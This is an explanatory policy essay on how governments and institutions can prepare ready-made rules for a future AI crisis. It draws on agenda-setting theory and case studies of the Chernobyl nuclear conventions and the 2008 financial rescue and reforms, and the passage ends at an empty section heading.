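# Preparing for a global AI crisis: how governments, institutions and companies can shape the rules that follow

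## What an AI crisis is, and why preparation could shape the rules that follow

Preparing for an AI crisis means doing in advance the work that governments, international institutions and companies would otherwise have to do in the middle of one. Some of this work is meant to limit the harm, such as creating a legal power to make a company switch off a system or setting up a direct line between two governments. Other work prepares for the laws and treaties that governments may adopt once a disaster has alarmed them. Interest in the subject comes largely from the observation that governments have for years declined to adopt binding international rules on AI, yet a bad enough event could lead them to adopt some within weeks. Whoever has a workable text at that moment may have a large say in the result.

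### Incident, crisis, response, rules

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm that existing bodies can handle by their usual procedures. An AI crisis is an event, or a chain of events, in which AI causes or nearly causes harm so severe or widespread that the usual procedures fail and political leaders must act quickly. Crisis response is what people do to stop and repair the harm. Post-crisis rules are the laws, agreements, institutions and standards that governments adopt because of the crisis and intend to keep after it ends.

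An invented example shows all four. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen payments for fraud, and an update causes it to block several thousand legitimate transfers. Staff notice, restore the previous version and report the problem to the national regulator. This is an AI incident. Now suppose that two hundred banks in thirty countries use the same system and install the update on the same night. By morning, wages have not arrived and hospitals cannot pay their suppliers. The banks cannot restore the old version because the developer has deleted it from its servers, and most of the regulators have no authority over the developer because it is a foreign company. When heads of government start calling each other, the incident has become an AI crisis. The crisis response takes four days, during which central banks guarantee the blocked payments, clerks release the urgent ones by hand, and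 engineers rebuild the old version. The following spring, the thirty countries sign an agreement that requires developers to keep earlier versions available and lets every regulator demand them. This agreement is part of the post-crisis rules. A government can handle the response well and the rules badly, for example by ending the blockage in a day and then passing a careless law.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, sorts the possible causes of a crisis into three groups. People may use AI deliberately to do harm, for example to engineer a pathogen. A system may malfunction without anyone intending harm, as when an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target. Or banks, hospitals and food distributors may all depend on a few AI providers that fail together. The invented bank failure combines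 malfunction with dependence, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect real crises to spread from one field to another in much the same way.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The expectation that preparation will help rests on two ideas from political science. John Kingdon set out the older one in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which examines why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. He described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, statistics, feedback on existing programmes or a disaster lead officials to see a condition as something they should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and changes in public mood. A proposal has its best chance when a recognised problem,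 a ready solution and political will meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window.

Political attention tends to move on before specialists can design a solution from nothing, so a proposal usually has to exist before the window opens to have a chance of being adopted. Timing is therefore most of the case for preparing drafts in advance, but a finished draft is not enough. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes later research that divides Kingdon's window in two. During an "agenda window" a government takes up the issue. During a "decision window" supporters still have to find the votes and get past those who can veto the measure. In one recent version of this model, the agenda window yields only a commitment to do something, and coalition-builders then bargain over the content. On that account, a good draft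 gives its owner little more than a starting position in the negotiation.

The second idea concerns the events that open windows. Kingdon wrote that problems often need "a little push" before people in government notice them, and he called an event that gives such a push a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for his book *After Disaster*, tightened Kingdon's loose definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, describes his version of a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

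Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get. The definition also excludes much of what could go wrong with AI. It excludes a slow loss of jobs because that is not sudden, and a dangerous failure that a company finds and fixes in private because the public and the government do not learn of it at the same time. Although COVID-19 received a great deal of attention in the news and in the US Congress, DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even it did not fit the classic definition, since it unfolded over months and experts had expected something like it.

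### How often disasters change policy

Events change what governments discuss more reliably than they change the law. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it.

Whether a crisis leads to new law depends heavily on the field. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw intense attention, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that they seldom lead to new policy, because the field is so contested that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They cite research in which single events rarely created an opportunity for new policy,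 and change came after experience of similar events had built up. They also warn against counting every new statute as a lesson learned, since many only send more money to existing programmes. AI regulation is also contested, with well-funded companies among the parties, so the school-shooting pattern is at least as plausible for it as the oil-spill pattern.

The broadest statistical test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared 85 countries that had reported to the United Nations on their disaster policies between 2007 and 2015. Governments graded their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The study measured how much each country's average grade changed from the first half of the period to the second. It then tested whether that change was related to the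 number of floods, storms and other natural hazard events in the first half, or to the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. Each of these was measured relative to the country's own long-term average.

The countries with unusually bad years did not improve most, as they should have if disasters drive reform. About three quarters of all the countries reported some progress, but it was generally unrelated to how frequent or severe their disasters were, with at most a weak tendency for countries with more or worse disasters to progress less. The result held when the researchers allowed for income, starting grades and type of hazard.

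This finding weakens the simple belief that a bigger disaster brings better rules. The evidence is limited, because governments graded themselves, the policies were national ones about natural hazards, and an average over 85 countries can hide a rare large reform. Results also differed between similar countries. Chile and Japan are both rich, and in those years both lost far more people to natural hazards than their long-term averages. Chile's grade then rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's barely moved, though Japan may have had less left to improve. Still, something other than the scale of the disaster must explain much of the variation between countries. Preparation is one candidate, but Nohrstedt and colleagues did not test it.

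### The argument from deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues believe that binding, enforceable international rules on many aspects of AI are nearly impossible under present conditions. They attribute this more to the interests of those involved than to a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate the many large AI companies based there itself, so it sees no reason to accept limits by treaty. China, in their judgement, cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to its training processes and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that shape its behaviour. Many other countries want American or Chinese technology, or the investment that comes with it, and no longer want strict rules.

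International institutions are poorly placed to break the stalemate. The United Nations negotiates by consensus, so its texts tend to be limited to what the least willing member will sign, and it generally cannot override a state on questions of technology. Public bodies also have far less money and information than the companies. When the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises on their risks, it committed £100 million over two years. By one estimate, major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Governments and publics also agree much less than they once did on what counts as credible evidence, which makes it hard for them to agree on how dangerous a system is.

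Since the paper appeared in March 2026, the two main rivals, the United States and China, have begun to talk. In September they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Yet President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026), so the deadlock over binding limits has continued despite these agreements.

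Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could make governments more likely to act, even if leaders understood the risks no better than before. Leaders would have less time to decide, the people who normally block decisions would lose some of their power to do so, and governments would begin to have more to lose from inaction than from cooperation. Their examples are Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, where experts had long understood the risks but governments acted only after the failure.

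They write that past crises have not reliably led to good governance but "do frequently produce governance of some kind", and that those who arrive unprepared have to live with what others decide. They therefore want governments, institutions and companies to prepare now, including by drafting ready-made agreements, which are treaties, protocols or laws that can be adopted quickly during or after a crisis. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer states and companies to reach a common solution beforehand. They also say that a crisis is not desirable.

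The disaster research casts doubt on the word "frequently". Another objection is that a useful warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a greater danger while there is still time to act on it, may never come. A crisis would also remove some of the obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues list while making others worse. Fear and rumour make it harder for people to agree on evidence, and an attack that Washington blamed on Beijing could deepen the rivalry that blocks agreement today. Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this. They expect lasting rules mainly from events whose nature is undeniable and which harm all the major powers alike, so the hopeful case applies to a much narrower set of events than "a crisis" suggests.

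### Four questions to put to a crisis

What decides whether a crisis leads to effective rules? Chatham House names four factors, which serve here as questions to put to the cases.

- How did people understand the event? If leaders treat it as an isolated failure, ordinary remedies seem sufficient. If they present it as a danger to many countries, unusual measures and joint decisions become easier to defend.
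- Who had authority, and did others accept it? Power tends to gather in a few hands during an emergency. Decisions come quickly where others regard those hands as legitimate, and the response stalls or splits where they do not.
- Which procedures already existed? These may be legal mandates, international forums or emergency routines. Officials in a crisis make faster use of what they have and rarely build such things from scratch.
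- Did the interests of the main actors align well enough for the rules to last? Without that, opponents can reverse a reform once attention fades.

The paper draws these factors from 2025 interviews with crisis experts and desk research on three crises chosen for their variety (the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19). It describes the exercise as "not a comprehensive crisis audit" and uses no statistical test. With so few cases, other explanations would fit about as well. The list is also not quite settled, since the paper's conclusion adds a fifth item, technical innovations. Framing and existing institutions have some independent support, because DeLeo and colleagues also count them among the conditions that make a focusing event more influential.

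The WannaCry attack illustrates these questions. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain it forced hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Political leaders told the public that the attack was global and had not singled out Britain. The National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation gave it enough authority to coordinate the response, much of it through informal contacts with private firms. By the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name.

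After the attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Internationally, the attack helped states and experts agree that hospitals should be off limits, but it led to few rules. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to a lack of procedures, since no international institution had jurisdiction over such an attack or had prepared a mechanism for dealing with it.

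## Chernobyl, 1986: nuclear agreements built on earlier drafts

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two treaties. One obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation may reach them. The other sets the terms on which states can ask for and give help. This was very quick for treaties open to the whole world. By comparison, the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with a fast-track procedure, according to an essay on warning shots in the newsletter theoptionspace.

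### From accident to treaty

Governments negotiated both treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and advises on its safety. Most of the dates here come from *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (IAEA, 1986), the report that the agency's Board of Governors sent to member states with the finished drafts. The Board decided on 21 May to have the agreements drafted. Government experts from 62 countries, chaired by a Dutch ambassador, began work on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. The Board forwarded the texts on 22 September, and the General Conference, where every member has a seat, adopted them at a special session four days later.

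The experts finished drafting the agreements before Soviet specialists gave a full account of the accident at a review meeting in the last week of August. Drafters can write a duty to warn other countries without knowing why a reactor exploded, but they need to know the cause to write a rule on reactor design.

The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1986) required the consent of only three states, followed by a thirty-day wait, and a state could consent simply by signing. The assistance convention entered into force on 26 February 1987. Argentina's expert was worried that so few states could bring a treaty into force, but the low threshold avoided the years of waiting for ratifications that often delay treaties.

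### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The IAEA had been working on both subjects since 1982. In February of that year, its Board asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident, which led to *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1984), also known as INFCIRC/310. The experts who had called for the guidelines wanted a text that neighbours could use as a model for a standing agreement, and that a country in trouble and a country willing to help could adopt during the emergency. The result was a ready-made agreement for pairs or small groups of states.

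*Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (IAEA, 1985), or INFCIRC/321, dealt with how countries should warn each other about nuclear accidents. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, prepared it in May 1984. They advised neighbouring states to agree in advance which events to report, what information to exchange and how to plan together.

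Neither document was binding, so the Soviet Union broke no obligation under either when it kept silent in April 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the guidelines on warning, which Soviet experts had helped to write, were the basis for the new notification agreement. When asked what difference the agreement would have made in April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

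The preamble to the other treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), mentions the IAEA's work on assistance guidelines. Comparing the guidelines with the conventions gives better evidence that the conventions drew on them.

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984–85 | Conventions, 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that call for a warning | A release that might cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same wording | Carried over |
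| Duty to warn | Neighbours "should" notify each other under arrangements of their own | A state "shall" notify all states that may be affected, and the IAEA | Hardened and widened |
| Content of the warning | Facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, measurements, protective steps | The same list, plus the known or assumed cause | Carried over and hardened |
| Contact points | On call day and night, with frequent tests of the lines | On call day and night | Hardened, without the tests |
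| Preparation in normal times | Exchange of plant data, joint plans, joint exercises | No duty | Dropped |
| Control of foreign helpers | The receiving state directs the work, and the helpers keep their own team leader | The same | Carried over |
| Cost of help | The receiving state pays unless the two agree otherwise | Helpers may offer help free and must weigh the needs of developing countries | Softened |
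| Legal protection of helpers | Protection from liability, and "necessary" immunities | Detailed immunity from arrest, lawsuits and taxes, which a state may decline when it joins | Hardened, with an opt-out |

The convention mostly kept the provisions on what states do once an accident has happened. It dropped most of what they would have had to do beforehand, as well as the most practical part of the 1985 guidelines' advice on when to warn, a test that an official could have applied without waiting for a political decision. Under that test, if a plant's emergency plan required the operator to alert authorities outside the plant, and the planning zone around the plant crossed a border, the neighbouring country was to be told at once.

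Argentina's expert complained that the draft did not reflect all the recommendations in INFCIRC/321, and named the chapters on reportable events and integrated planning. Iran's expert thought a warning would be useful only if plans already existed. He proposed a clause under which states "may consider" making arrangements that included advance planning for emergencies, and then offered to delete the word "emergency". The American expert still objected, and Iran withdrew the proposal.

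### What the conventions require

Under the notification convention, a state where an accident happens must immediately tell the IAEA and every country that may be physically affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then supply the details in the table and keep them up to date. The IAEA passes the notification on to its members and other affected states. The duty to notify covers any reactor "wherever located", including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear material and radioactive power sources in space.

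The state that has the accident judges whether the duty applies. Italy's expert objected that this state would decide both whether radiation might cross a border and whether the amount mattered. He had proposed, together with Austria and Switzerland, a trigger that would be harder to evade. Under it, a government would have to warn others whenever a release led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Some experts replied that this went beyond what the Board had asked for, and the proposal failed.

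Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in September, blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. Under the convention, a government that misjudged an accident in the same way today could give the same excuse. The rejected trigger would have applied when the Soviet authorities evacuated the town of Pripyat on 27 April, a day before the Swedish measurements.

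The hardest dispute concerned nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted the duty to report to cover every nuclear accident, and Iran proposed naming weapons and weapons tests explicitly. The United States refused, citing national security. According to the IAEA record, the American expert had instructions until the day before the final meeting to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. On the last morning the chairman tried again, and the experts settled on an extra article under which states "may" report other accidents. The American, British and Chinese experts said their governments would report them voluntarily, and the Soviet expert said the article created the conditions for his government to do the same. Sweden accepted the result "only with the greatest reluctance".

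The assistance convention requires less. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. It must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of its capabilities, which experts and equipment it could lend.

Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, provides compensation for damage an accident causes abroad, or gives anyone the power to inspect a plant or penalise a state that fails to report an accident. Disputes can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of this when it joins. India's expert described the aim of the talks as making the world just a little safer. Many states have joined on these terms, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

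### Reactor safety took eight years

Delegations brought further proposals on nuclear safety to the special session in September 1986, including a set from Mexico on behalf of the developing countries in the Group of 77. The conference referred these to the Board for more discussion. IAEA minutes of the session record that Austria felt able to join the consensus because the referral kept its own proposal under consideration.

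In 1991 an international conference called for a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten years after the notification convention. Its members must keep their nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, and they must assess the safety of their plants. They report on this at regular meetings, where the other members question them. The convention covers only civil power plants on land, and it sets no numerical limits or penalties. It restored part of what the experts had dropped in 1986 by requiring members to test their emergency plans routinely and give neighbouring states the information they need to plan.

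An attempt to strengthen the convention failed. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, but as theoptionspace points out, the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed to amend the convention's article on design and construction. New plants would have had to be built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to limit long-term contamination outside the site. Owners of existing plants would have had to work towards the same goal. In February 2015 the convention's members met in Vienna to consider the amendment but could not agree. The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, was among the opponents. The members instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal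 force.

### Draft, cost or agreement between the powers?

One explanation for the difference is that the texts on warning and assistance were further advanced in 1986 than anything on reactor safety. This accounts well for the experts needing only 26 days. The earlier texts already defined a reportable event and listed the information to supply, so the delegations could spend their effort on weapons, which the guidelines for nuclear facilities did not cover.

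But the lack of a text cannot be the main reason safety rules lagged. The IAEA already had a programme of detailed safety codes and guides for power plants, which it had reassessed after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979. Turning these technical documents into a treaty would have taken work, but hardly eight years. In 2015 the members had a short, finished amendment and rejected it.

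The essay in theoptionspace gives most of the credit to the IAEA itself. The Soviet Union was already a member, both Cold War blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft treaties, so nobody had to create a new forum during the crisis. This is plausible, but the agency's contribution is hard to separate from the draft's because the agency had also produced the guidelines.

Cost explains more. A duty to warn requires a staffed contact point and, after an accident, a message. A duty to assist that a state may decline costs almost nothing until the state chooses to help. The Swiss amendment could have meant expensive work on old reactors. The 1986 texts show the same pattern, and they are stronger evidence because the negotiators, the accident and the forum were the same throughout. The guidelines contained both cheap and expensive provisions, and the ones dropped were mainly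 expensive, such as joint exercises. However, money does not explain everything. Iran's clause on planning would have obliged nobody to do anything, and reporting an accident with a warhead is cheap, but the United States wanted to protect secrecy there. The explanation therefore has to include lost secrecy and freedom of action as well as money.

Agreement between the major powers could also explain the outcome in every case. The United States and the Soviet Union had both helped to write the guidelines on warning, both joined the consensus in August 1986, and the binding duty covers only what the United States did not object to. In 2015 the United States opposed the amendment, and it failed. But the powers agreed partly because the terms required little of them. The accident also influenced them somewhat. The United States changed its position within a day, though its late concession only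 added the word "may". The American expert attributed the concession to the public's urgent wish for the conventions and to calls from many national leaders.

The Chernobyl case supports a fairly modest claim for ready-made AI agreements like those Wilkinson and colleagues propose. When the main states are willing to accept a rule, a draft lets them adopt it while the public is still paying attention, and much of its wording may survive into the treaty. But the provisions its drafters consider most important might not. The 1985 guidelines treated preparation in normal times as essential, yet the convention contains almost no provisions for it.

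It is impossible to tell from one case whether the draft was necessary. Sixty-two governments under that much public pressure might have written a short treaty on warnings without it, perhaps a few months later. It is also unclear how much of the agreement existed before the guidelines were written. Governments had been willing to write advice on warning and assistance in 1983 and 1984 partly because they disagreed less about these subjects than about others, which would also have made a treaty comparatively easy with or without a draft.

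## The financial crisis of 2008: rescue plans and reforms prepared in advance

The Chernobyl conventions grew out of advice that governments had already accepted. US Treasury officials had no such backing when they wrote a plan for rescuing the banking system in the spring of 2008, and they expected Congress to refuse the money. A law professor publicly proposed a regulator for consumer loans in 2007, and Congress created one in 2010. A forum of financial officials, most of them from rich countries, had existed since 1999. Governments turned it into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

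The crisis began with risky American mortgages, which banks had packaged into securities and sold to investors around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which institutions would bear the losses, and lenders grew wary of all of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Within days, large industrial companies were telling the Treasury that they might soon run short of cash.

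### The "Break the Glass" memorandum

Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in July 2006. At the economic team's first meeting with the president after that, he said that they had to plan for a crisis, as a former assistant secretary recalled in an interview, PBS's *Michele Davis* (2009). His staff considered emergencies as different as a terrorist attack, a huge power failure and the collapse of a large financial company. They began to plan for a failing banking system only in early 2008, and the work became urgent when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. Two officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memorandum and revised it more than a dozen times in discussions with colleagues and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, lists its four options:

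- The government could buy the bad mortgage assets from the banks.
- It could insure those assets against loss.
- It could buy shares in banks and so give them capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.
- It could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default.

The plan was for a $500 billion fund and took into account an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. Paulson preferred to buy the assets. Jester, Nason and Norton, who helped design the later rescue at the Treasury, write in *Recapitalizing the Banking System* (2018) that he opposed almost anything people could call nationalisation. He also feared that government-owned banks would struggle to become profitable and private again.

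On 15 April Paulson took the memo to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman. According to Sorkin's *Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013), the ten-page memo warned that buying assets would not help homeowners or guarantee that banks resumed lending. Kashkari later described the memo as "No details, just concepts", as quoted in McCormick's *Break the Glass* (2023).

### A plan without legal authority

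All four options needed approval from Congress. In April 2008 the economy was still growing and the government had only begun to send out tax rebates to support it, so Swagel found it "unimaginable" that Congress would give the Treasury such a fund. Jester and colleagues also recall a fear that a public refusal would set off the collapse the request was meant to prevent. Paulson and Bernanke could ask only once they could honestly say that the system was about to fail, and Swagel thought that might be too late. The memo therefore stayed secret and unused for five months.

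During those months the Treasury did obtain legal powers for a narrower problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies at the centre of the mortgage market, had about $5 trillion in liabilities. In 2006 Paulson had failed to get Congress to pass a bill giving their regulator more power over them. On 13 July 2008, with investors losing confidence in both companies, he asked for those powers again, along with authority to lend to the companies and invest in them. Congress agreed by 30 July. On 7 September the regulator took control of both companies without another vote in Congress, much sooner than anyone had expected to use the new law.

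Eight days later Lehman failed. The Treasury had no legal power to save it, and Paulson and Bernanke maintained that the Federal Reserve could not lend to an insolvent firm. Swagel concedes that the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent against Lehman's remaining assets to buy time for an orderly closure. He also admits that the Treasury misjudged the consequences of the failure because officials thought investors had received ample warning. So more legal authority might not have changed the decision, but officials had far fewer choices without it. According to the transcript Borak quotes in *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows*, Bernanke told colleagues that week that the government should ideally decide before a crisis when it will intervene and on what terms.

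### Thirteen days from request to law

On the night of 17 September, Treasury and Federal Reserve staff discussed possible responses by phone. Swagel writes that the main options were familiar from the spring. Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders the next evening, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. One section would have barred any court or agency from reviewing the Secretary's decisions.

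That section caused an uproar. Swagel says the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, but he calls its brevity a communication mistake that led to later recriminations. The House of Representatives rejected a negotiated bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. The Senate then added higher deposit insurance and numerous tax benefits, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008). The House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 votes to 171.

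The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) released the money in stages and let Congress block the last $350 billion. It also created a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. The act reflects all four of the memo's options to some degree.

| Option in the memo | In the law of October 2008 | What the Treasury did |
|---|---|---|
| Buy bad assets | The main purpose | Cancelled the planned auctions in November 2008 |
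| Insure bad assets | Compulsory if the Treasury set up the purchase programme | Announced insurance, with the Federal Reserve, for some assets of Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy shares in banks | Not named, but possible under a broad clause | Set aside $250 billion |
| Refinance risky mortgages | Changes to an existing refinancing scheme | Left any large programme for homeowners to the next administration |

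The law's broad clause mattered more than anything in the memo. It let the Treasury Secretary buy "any other financial instrument" if he judged this necessary for financial stability, consulted the Federal Reserve's chairman and told Congress in writing. Jester and colleagues had doubted from the start that buying assets would be enough, and thought it important that any law give the Treasury wide powers.

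### Why the Treasury bought shares instead

Markets kept falling after the law passed, and buying assets would have been slow. Banks and investors held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans, and the Treasury needed a way to price them. Officials expected to hold the first auctions in December, for a few hundred million dollars, and eventually to buy $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Spending the money at that pace would have taken two years or more.

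Buying shares in a bank also helped it more per dollar than buying its bad assets. A dollar spent on bad assets removes a dollar of them, while Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital lets a bank support $8 to $12 of lending. Buying assets directly strengthens a bank's capital only if the government pays more than their value in the bank's accounts. A low auction price could also have made other banks look insolvent.

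Congress had added conditions that made the auctions even harder. Sellers had to give the government warrants (rights to buy their shares), which made it difficult to compare banks' offers. The Treasury could buy shares without valuing the loans. Like the duty to warn in the Chernobyl convention, share purchases could work before anyone had established exactly what had gone wrong.

The Treasury completed its terms for investing in banks between 9 and 13 October. Its staff had earlier worked on a scheme to match private investment, but dropped it because banks could no longer find private investors. The government could not force healthy banks to take its money, so the new terms had to be attractive. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and normally carry no vote. The dividend was 5 per cent for five years, then rose to 9 per cent to encourage banks to repay. The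 nine largest banks accepted on 13 October, and by late January the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions.

Swagel says that the original plan was sincere and that Paulson changed course because markets deteriorated. He argues that a proposal to buy shares would have won no votes from House Republicans. This is a guess, but the defeat of the milder bill makes it believable. However, Jester and colleagues write that Paulson had changed his mind before the law passed. After the first House vote, they and Bernanke told him that the government would most likely have to inject capital, and Paulson then told President Bush that this would probably be necessary. Congress approved a fund that its sponsors had said would buy mortgage assets, and eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would buy shares. Swagel acknowledges that poor explanations of the change increased hostility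 in Congress.

The rescue calmed the markets somewhat. The premium that banks charged each other for one-month loans fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to 1, which was still twice its level before Lehman failed. It is hard to say how much the share purchases contributed, because the government began to guarantee banks' new debt at the same time. Jester and colleagues say the programme made an overall profit for taxpayers, but they are judging their own work. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

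The memo probably saved officials some time choosing among options, but they still had to write the bill, find the votes and design the programme during the panic. The Treasury ended up relying on an option that Paulson had resisted in the spring, on terms that were not in the memo.

### The consumer regulator

The oversight panel's chair, Harvard law professor Elizabeth Warren, had already proposed a new regulator in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, an essay in the summer 2007 issue of the journal *Democracy*. She observed that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down their house, but could take out a mortgage with the same chance of putting them on the street. A federal commission had overseen the safety of household goods since the 1970s, while consumer credit was left to several agencies that mostly had other priorities. Warren wanted a similar commission for financial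 products. It would set disclosure guidelines for lenders, collect data, review new products and require changes to dangerous ones before companies could sell them.

Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2009, and in June the Obama administration proposed a Consumer Financial Protection Agency as part of its financial reforms. The House passed a version in December. The Senate preferred a bureau inside the Federal Reserve, and that version became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010.

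The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over powers from seven agencies. It could write rules for most consumer lenders, inspect the larger banks and act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. But it could not require companies to get approval before selling a product, a requirement that had been the strictest part of Warren's plan. Congress also exempted most car dealers and let a council of other regulators overturn the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote.

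Warren's idea had advantages that the Treasury memo lacked. It was public, so supporters had three years to organise behind it and turn it into bills. The Democrats, who were more sympathetic to it, won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress in November 2008. Consumer protection also did not have to be in place within days to be useful. Congress might have created something similar without her, since the Bush Treasury had recommended a separate regulator of business conduct in a long-term reform plan of March 2008. But her essay gave reformers a simple account of what had gone wrong and an institution to ask for.

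The bureau's opponents never accepted it. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work, and later that year Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by almost half. The proposal prepared in advance had become law, but without agreement between the two parties.

### The Financial Stability Board and Basel III

The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital both had predecessors, although Wilkinson and colleagues write that the financial crisis "produced" them. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. In April 2008, the month Paulson showed Bernanke the memo, the forum gave G7 ministers a report recommending stronger rules on banks' capital and cash reserves. A year later, leaders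 of the G20, which also includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, met in London and turned the forum into the Financial Stability Board.

The board kept the forum's chairman, its small secretariat in Basel and its habit of deciding by consensus. It still had no power to bind anyone. Its new charter committed members to apply international financial standards and to let other members review how they did so. The number of countries and territories represented doubled from 12 to 24.

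Basel III came from an even older body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks founded in 1974. The committee had already issued international capital rules in 1988 and 2004. Those rules measured a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Basel III kept this method and the overall minimum of 8 per cent, but required much more of the capital to be common equity, the kind that absorbs losses most reliably. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets had needed at least $2 billion of common equity, and now needed at least $4.5 billion, plus a buffer of $2.5 billion. If it used the buffer in bad times, it would have to restrict its dividends.

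Basel III also added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which the earlier international rules had lacked. This ratio ignores risk weights, in case banks underestimate their risks. Two new liquidity rules required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and to fund long-term assets largely with money that was unlikely to be withdrawn within a year.

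The Basel Committee published its first proposals for Basel III in December 2009 and the final text a year later, whereas the previous set of rules had taken five years. It could work this quickly because it already had staff, definitions and methods in place. This supports the conclusion of Wilkinson and colleagues that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions. The crisis also made banks less able to resist the new rules, but they still won long delays, and the main requirements were phased in until 2019.

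### Who sat at the table

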